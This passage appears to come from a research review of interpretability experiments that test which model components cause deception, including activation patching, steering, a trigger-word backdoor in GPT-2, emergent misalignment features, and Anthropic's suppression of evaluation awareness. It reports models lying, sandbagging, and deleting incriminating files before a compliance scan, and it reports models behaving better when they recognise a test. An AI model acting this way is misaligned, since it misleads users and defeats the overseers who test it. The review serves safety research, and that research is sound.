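3. Run it on the deceptive version, overwrite those heads' activations with the saved ones, token by token, and measure how probable the deceptive sentence still is.

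The deceptive version is the clean run because it contains the behaviour being studied. Copying activations into it from the honest version is therefore noising. Merrill and Srivastava did not run the matching denoising experiment, so their patching results are evidence only about necessity.

They ranked the heads with a gradient-based estimate and chose the smallest set that at least halved the probability of the deceptive sentence on a sample of card games. They then tested this set on new card games and the other situations. The table gives the percentage fall in the geometric mean of the sentence's token probabilities. In each cell, the first figure is for new card games and the second is for the other situations.

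| Model | Heads patched | Honest activations | Activations from unrelated deceptive sentences | Honest activations in random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 (4.1%) | 57.6 / 52.8 | 32.5 / 18.7 | 10.4 / 12.6 |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 (3.3%) | 53.2 / 48.2 | 34.3 / 20.6 | 13.6 / 11.4 |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 (0.8%) | 45.5 / 30.7 | 34.2 / 21.0 | 2.5 / 3.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 (8.3%) | 75.4 / 77.3 | 67.1 / 69.1 | 27.9 / 28.8 |

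The chosen heads mattered far more than random ones, and a set chosen using a card game also worked on car sales and salary negotiations. This is good evidence that the same heads matter across quite different situations.

It is weaker evidence that those heads carry deception. Replacing their activations with ones from other *deceptive* sentences also made the original sentence much less likely. In the card game, the drop in log-probability was 46% to 79% as large as with honest activations, depending on the model. In GPT-OSS-20B, adding an average deceptive-minus-honest direction to the heads cut the probability of the deceptive sentence by about half in the other situations. A push towards deception should not make a deceptive sentence less likely, so these heads seem sensitive to almost any disturbance.

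Merrill and Srivastava point out that the unrelated sentences come from different conversations, which makes them disruptive in itself. The honest activations still did more damage in every model, and the researchers conclude that honest information causes the difference. But the honest sentence also differs from the deceptive one in its wording. Both versions share all the text before the commitment sentence, so the heads' activations can differ only because the words do. Overwriting them partly replaces information about one sentence with information about another, which would make the original wording harder to predict whatever the sentences were about. A better control would use a second deceptive sentence written from the same starting point. If it did as little damage as the random heads, the evidence for the researchers' conclusion would be much stronger.

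The measure has a related limit. Halving the probability of each token in a 20-token sentence makes that sentence about a million times less likely, but the model could still express the same deceptive decision in other words.

A smaller experiment measured behaviour directly. For each chosen head in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers averaged the difference between its activations on honest and deceptive commitment sentences in the card game. They added the resulting directions while the model wrote its next 50 tokens, starting from ten points per situation where deception was likely. The share of deceptive endings fell from 63.0% to 51.9% on average, and it fell in every situation. The researchers describe the effect as modest and note that the model could commit to deceiving again once the steering stopped. Steering these heads towards honesty is therefore enough to prevent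 some deception in one model. This doesn't show that the deception needed these heads, because steering can override a decision the model reached through other components.

### A direction that can be read but not used

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested both necessity and sufficiency and found almost no effect in either test, although the lies were easy to detect. The three models tested came from different families and had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Nyoma used a role-play prompt that instructed them to stay in character and treat a true fact as false.

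Activations cannot be compared directly across models because each model has its own dimensions. Nyoma therefore ran the same 48 neutral prompts through every model and described each activation by its similarity to that model's activations on those prompts. With this shared description, a classifier trained on one model's lies could be applied to another model. On average, it ranked a random lie above a random honest answer 93% of the time.

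Some of this success may come from prompt length, since the role-play prompts were longer than the plain questions. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match, the scores between the Qwen and SmolLM2 models were still 0.87 to 0.90. But scores involving the third model, Phi-3, fell sharply, in one case from 0.96 to almost 0, so the classifier got nearly every comparison backwards. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 reacts unusually strongly to the padding but leaves the question open.

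Nyoma then steered the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, along the difference between its average activations on lies and on honest answers. Nyoma added this direction to honest runs to induce lies and subtracted it from dishonest runs to restore honest answers.

Adding the direction did not produce a plausible false answer for any of the 8 facts, at any layer or strength. It had seemed to work on all 8 when Nyoma counted a success whenever the right answer disappeared from the output, but those outputs were mostly incoherent. For example, the model wrote "Harmony" in place of "Mercury". Moderate strengths made the model say it wasn't sure. Subtracting the direction did not restore the truth in any of the 8 cases.

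With only 8 attempts, the true success rate in either direction could be as high as 37%. The change from 8 to 0 is more useful because it shows how easily a loose scoring rule can count damage as deception.

Nyoma concludes that deception in these models is "linearly readable but not linearly writable" and describes the direction that failed as the one that separated lies across families. The procedures don't support that description, because the classifier used similarities to 48 reference activations, whereas the steering used a raw difference between activations in a single model. The 0.93 and the two zeros are therefore results for different things. The raw difference also contains everything else that distinguishes a fiction game from a plain question, which may be why steering produced story-like text. But a direction taken from a bluffing game worked no better, so the fiction framing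 can't be the whole explanation.

Another experiment in the same paper had a small positive result. Nyoma trained GPT-2 small to answer questions correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and then to answer wrongly. On 20 new questions with the trigger, the model averaged 7.7 correct answers over three training runs. Adding an honest-minus-deceptive direction raised the average to 10.0. Nyoma reports no comparison with a random direction, so it is unclear how much of this gain is specific to honesty. Still, the "not writable" conclusion rests on one model with 1.5 billion parameters, and on lies the model told on request.

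### Related behaviours with results in both directions

Researchers have had more success in both directions with behaviours that only resemble deception. In an early test of how models judge statements they read, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave Llama models a series of statements labelled true or false and measured how the models labelled the next one. Adding a "truth" direction made the models more likely to label a false statement true, and subtracting it made them more likely to label a true statement false.

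Both experiments used steering, so they show that shifting activations along the truth direction is enough to change a model's judgement, but not that its ordinary judgements depend on that direction. A model needs some representation of the truth to lie knowingly, but it can also represent a statement as false and honestly say so. A truth direction is therefore at most one part of deception.

Work on emergent misalignment comes closer to testing both necessity and sufficiency. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrowly harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features in GPT-4o that became more active after such training. When they amplified one of these features, associated with morally questionable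 characters, the original model gave harmful answers. Suppressing the feature in the retrained model reduced such answers.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a direction with similar effects in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding it to the original model induced misalignment. Ablating it reduced misalignment in the retrained model and in versions trained on different harmful data. Success across these versions is stronger evidence than success in a single model, because it suggests that different kinds of harmful training make the model rely on much the same direction.

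These two studies mostly measured behaviour other than deception. A model that openly recommends violence is misaligned but hides nothing. Bad medical advice is closer to deception because it can mislead a user, but the scoring doesn't establish that the model knows the advice is bad and is trying to create a false belief. The studies support a claim about harmful behaviour that researchers had trained into a model, and deception may or may not depend on the same features.

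### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Developers report some interventions on much larger models in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model before release. Anthropic's interventions mostly concern evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it recognises the test will look safer than it is, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

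Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an experiment that tests whether the model's good behaviour requires it to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic found directions for this recognition in two ways. One contrasts activations on paired texts, such as a statement that the assistant is being tested and a statement that it is talking with a user. The other uses sparse autoencoder features, including one for fake or suspicious content. Anthropic then subtracted these directions while the model worked through scenarios that tempted it to misbehave.

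| Scenarios | Normal runs that mention a test | Misaligned actions, normal runs | Misaligned actions, highest rate with suppression | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works for a company facing a compliance scan and can delete incriminating files without leaving a record. It normally refused, but with one direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Its normal refusal had not mentioned a test, so Anthropic suggests that the model may have recognised one without saying so. Anthropic also considers a more mundane explanation, that the intervention somewhat degraded the model's reasoning.

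To check for general damage, Anthropic steered along ten random features, none of which produced a misaligned action on the 100 prompts. These are a good control for the sparse autoencoder features, which had the same length, but a weaker one for the contrast directions, whose lengths varied. The direction that led to the deleted files was a contrast direction. Anthropic also chose steering strengths that made the effects as visible as possible without badly degrading the output, and the 8–9% comes from the most effective of several directions.

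In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the fake-content feature made the model more likely to follow harmful instructions. For example, it trained a system on user data marked "do not use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The largest effects were well outside the range that random features produced.

Anthropic also tested whether four of the features predicted which of 1,000 unmodified responses from an earlier version of the model were misaligned. Few intervention studies examine unmodified responses like this. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only weakly, though better than chance. They therefore seem to play some part in the model's normal behaviour, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

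Anthropic concluded that the model's tendency to avoid misaligned behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. It added that strategic deception isn't needed to explain this, because recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. That caution seems right, because the experiment shows that good behaviour sometimes depended on these directions but doesn't show why it did.

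### The same test on later models

In 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment for its Claude Opus 4.6 system card, with a better control. The random directions now also came from contrasting pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and another about it leaving. Of the four test-related directions, only the contrast between testing and conversation clearly increased misaligned behaviour. The model mainly cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator. Its unprompted deception of users rose less.

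One evaluation tested deception specifically by asking the model to subtly mislead a user. Its scores stayed close to zero whichever direction Anthropic suppressed, so the model's refusal to deceive didn't seem to depend on those directions, at least at the strength tested. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime also stayed near zero.

These null results would be stronger evidence if suppression had removed the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic checked this in the blackmail scenario with an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words. Suppression almost eliminated statements about being tested, but the oracle still detected signs of awareness in a fairly large share of responses. The check was sensitive because it counted a response as aware if the description of any of 50 sampled tokens mentioned a test. Even so, the model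 may have behaved well because it still recognised the test.

Anthropic used the same method to look for sandbagging, a form of deception in which a model deliberately underperforms. If the model were hiding knowledge of biology because it recognised a test, suppressing that recognition should have raised its scores. Suppressing the test-related directions had no significant effect on its scores on two sets of biology questions, nor did suppressing directions linked to refusal. This is evidence against sandbagging that depends on those directions, but the experiment would not have detected sandbagging that works another way.

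Anthropic offers two interpretations of the increase in misuse. The model may help with misuse more often in real conversations than the tests suggest. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as cautious in real conversations.

Anthropic used features for deception and other concepts to monitor transcripts from the training of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the system card. This monitoring tests neither necessity nor sufficiency. In its summary of the card for Claude Sonnet 5, also from 2026, Anthropic reports that the model mentions significantly more often than its predecessors that it is being tested, and that this awareness has so far had "only modest behavioral effects".

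### Which sides researchers have tested

| Study | Models | Where the behaviour came from | Removing or suppressing | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Srivastava | Four open models, 7–20 billion parameters | The model's choice, with a goal and options from the prompt | Deceptive sentence less likely; 63.0% to 51.9% deceptive endings in one model | Not tested |
| Nyoma, role play | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Instructions | 0 of 8 truths restored | 0 of 8 coherent lies |
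| Nyoma, trigger word | GPT-2 small | Training | 7.7 to 10.0 right answers out of 20 | Not tested |
| OpenAI; Soligo and colleagues | GPT-4o; Qwen, 14 billion parameters | Training | Less misalignment | Misalignment induced |
| Anthropic, test recognition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The model's choice in a scripted scenario | Up to 8–9% misaligned actions | Not reported |
| Anthropic, test recognition | Claude Opus 4.6 | The model's choice in a scripted scenario | More cooperation with misuse; user deception near zero | Not reported |

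In the two Anthropic rows, the researchers suppressed the models' recognition of a test, so a rise in misaligned actions is evidence about what good behaviour depends on. These experiments used the largest models, but they didn't identify any component that produces deception. The experiments on lying used much smaller models, as did Tiwari and colleagues' ablations in a Gemma model instructed to misjudge facts.

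Interventions have clearly succeeded in both directions only for emergent misalignment, where researchers had trained the behaviour in and could compare the model before and after. Nobody has such a comparison for a model that deceives without special training. The closest substitute is Merrill and Srivastava's set of matched continuations, in which the same model, starting from the same text, deceives in one continuation and not in the other. A denoising test would copy the chosen heads' activations from the deceptive continuation into the honest one, then let the model continue writing. If the model went on to deceive more often than after a patch from a different honest continuation, those heads would be enough to restore some of the deception.
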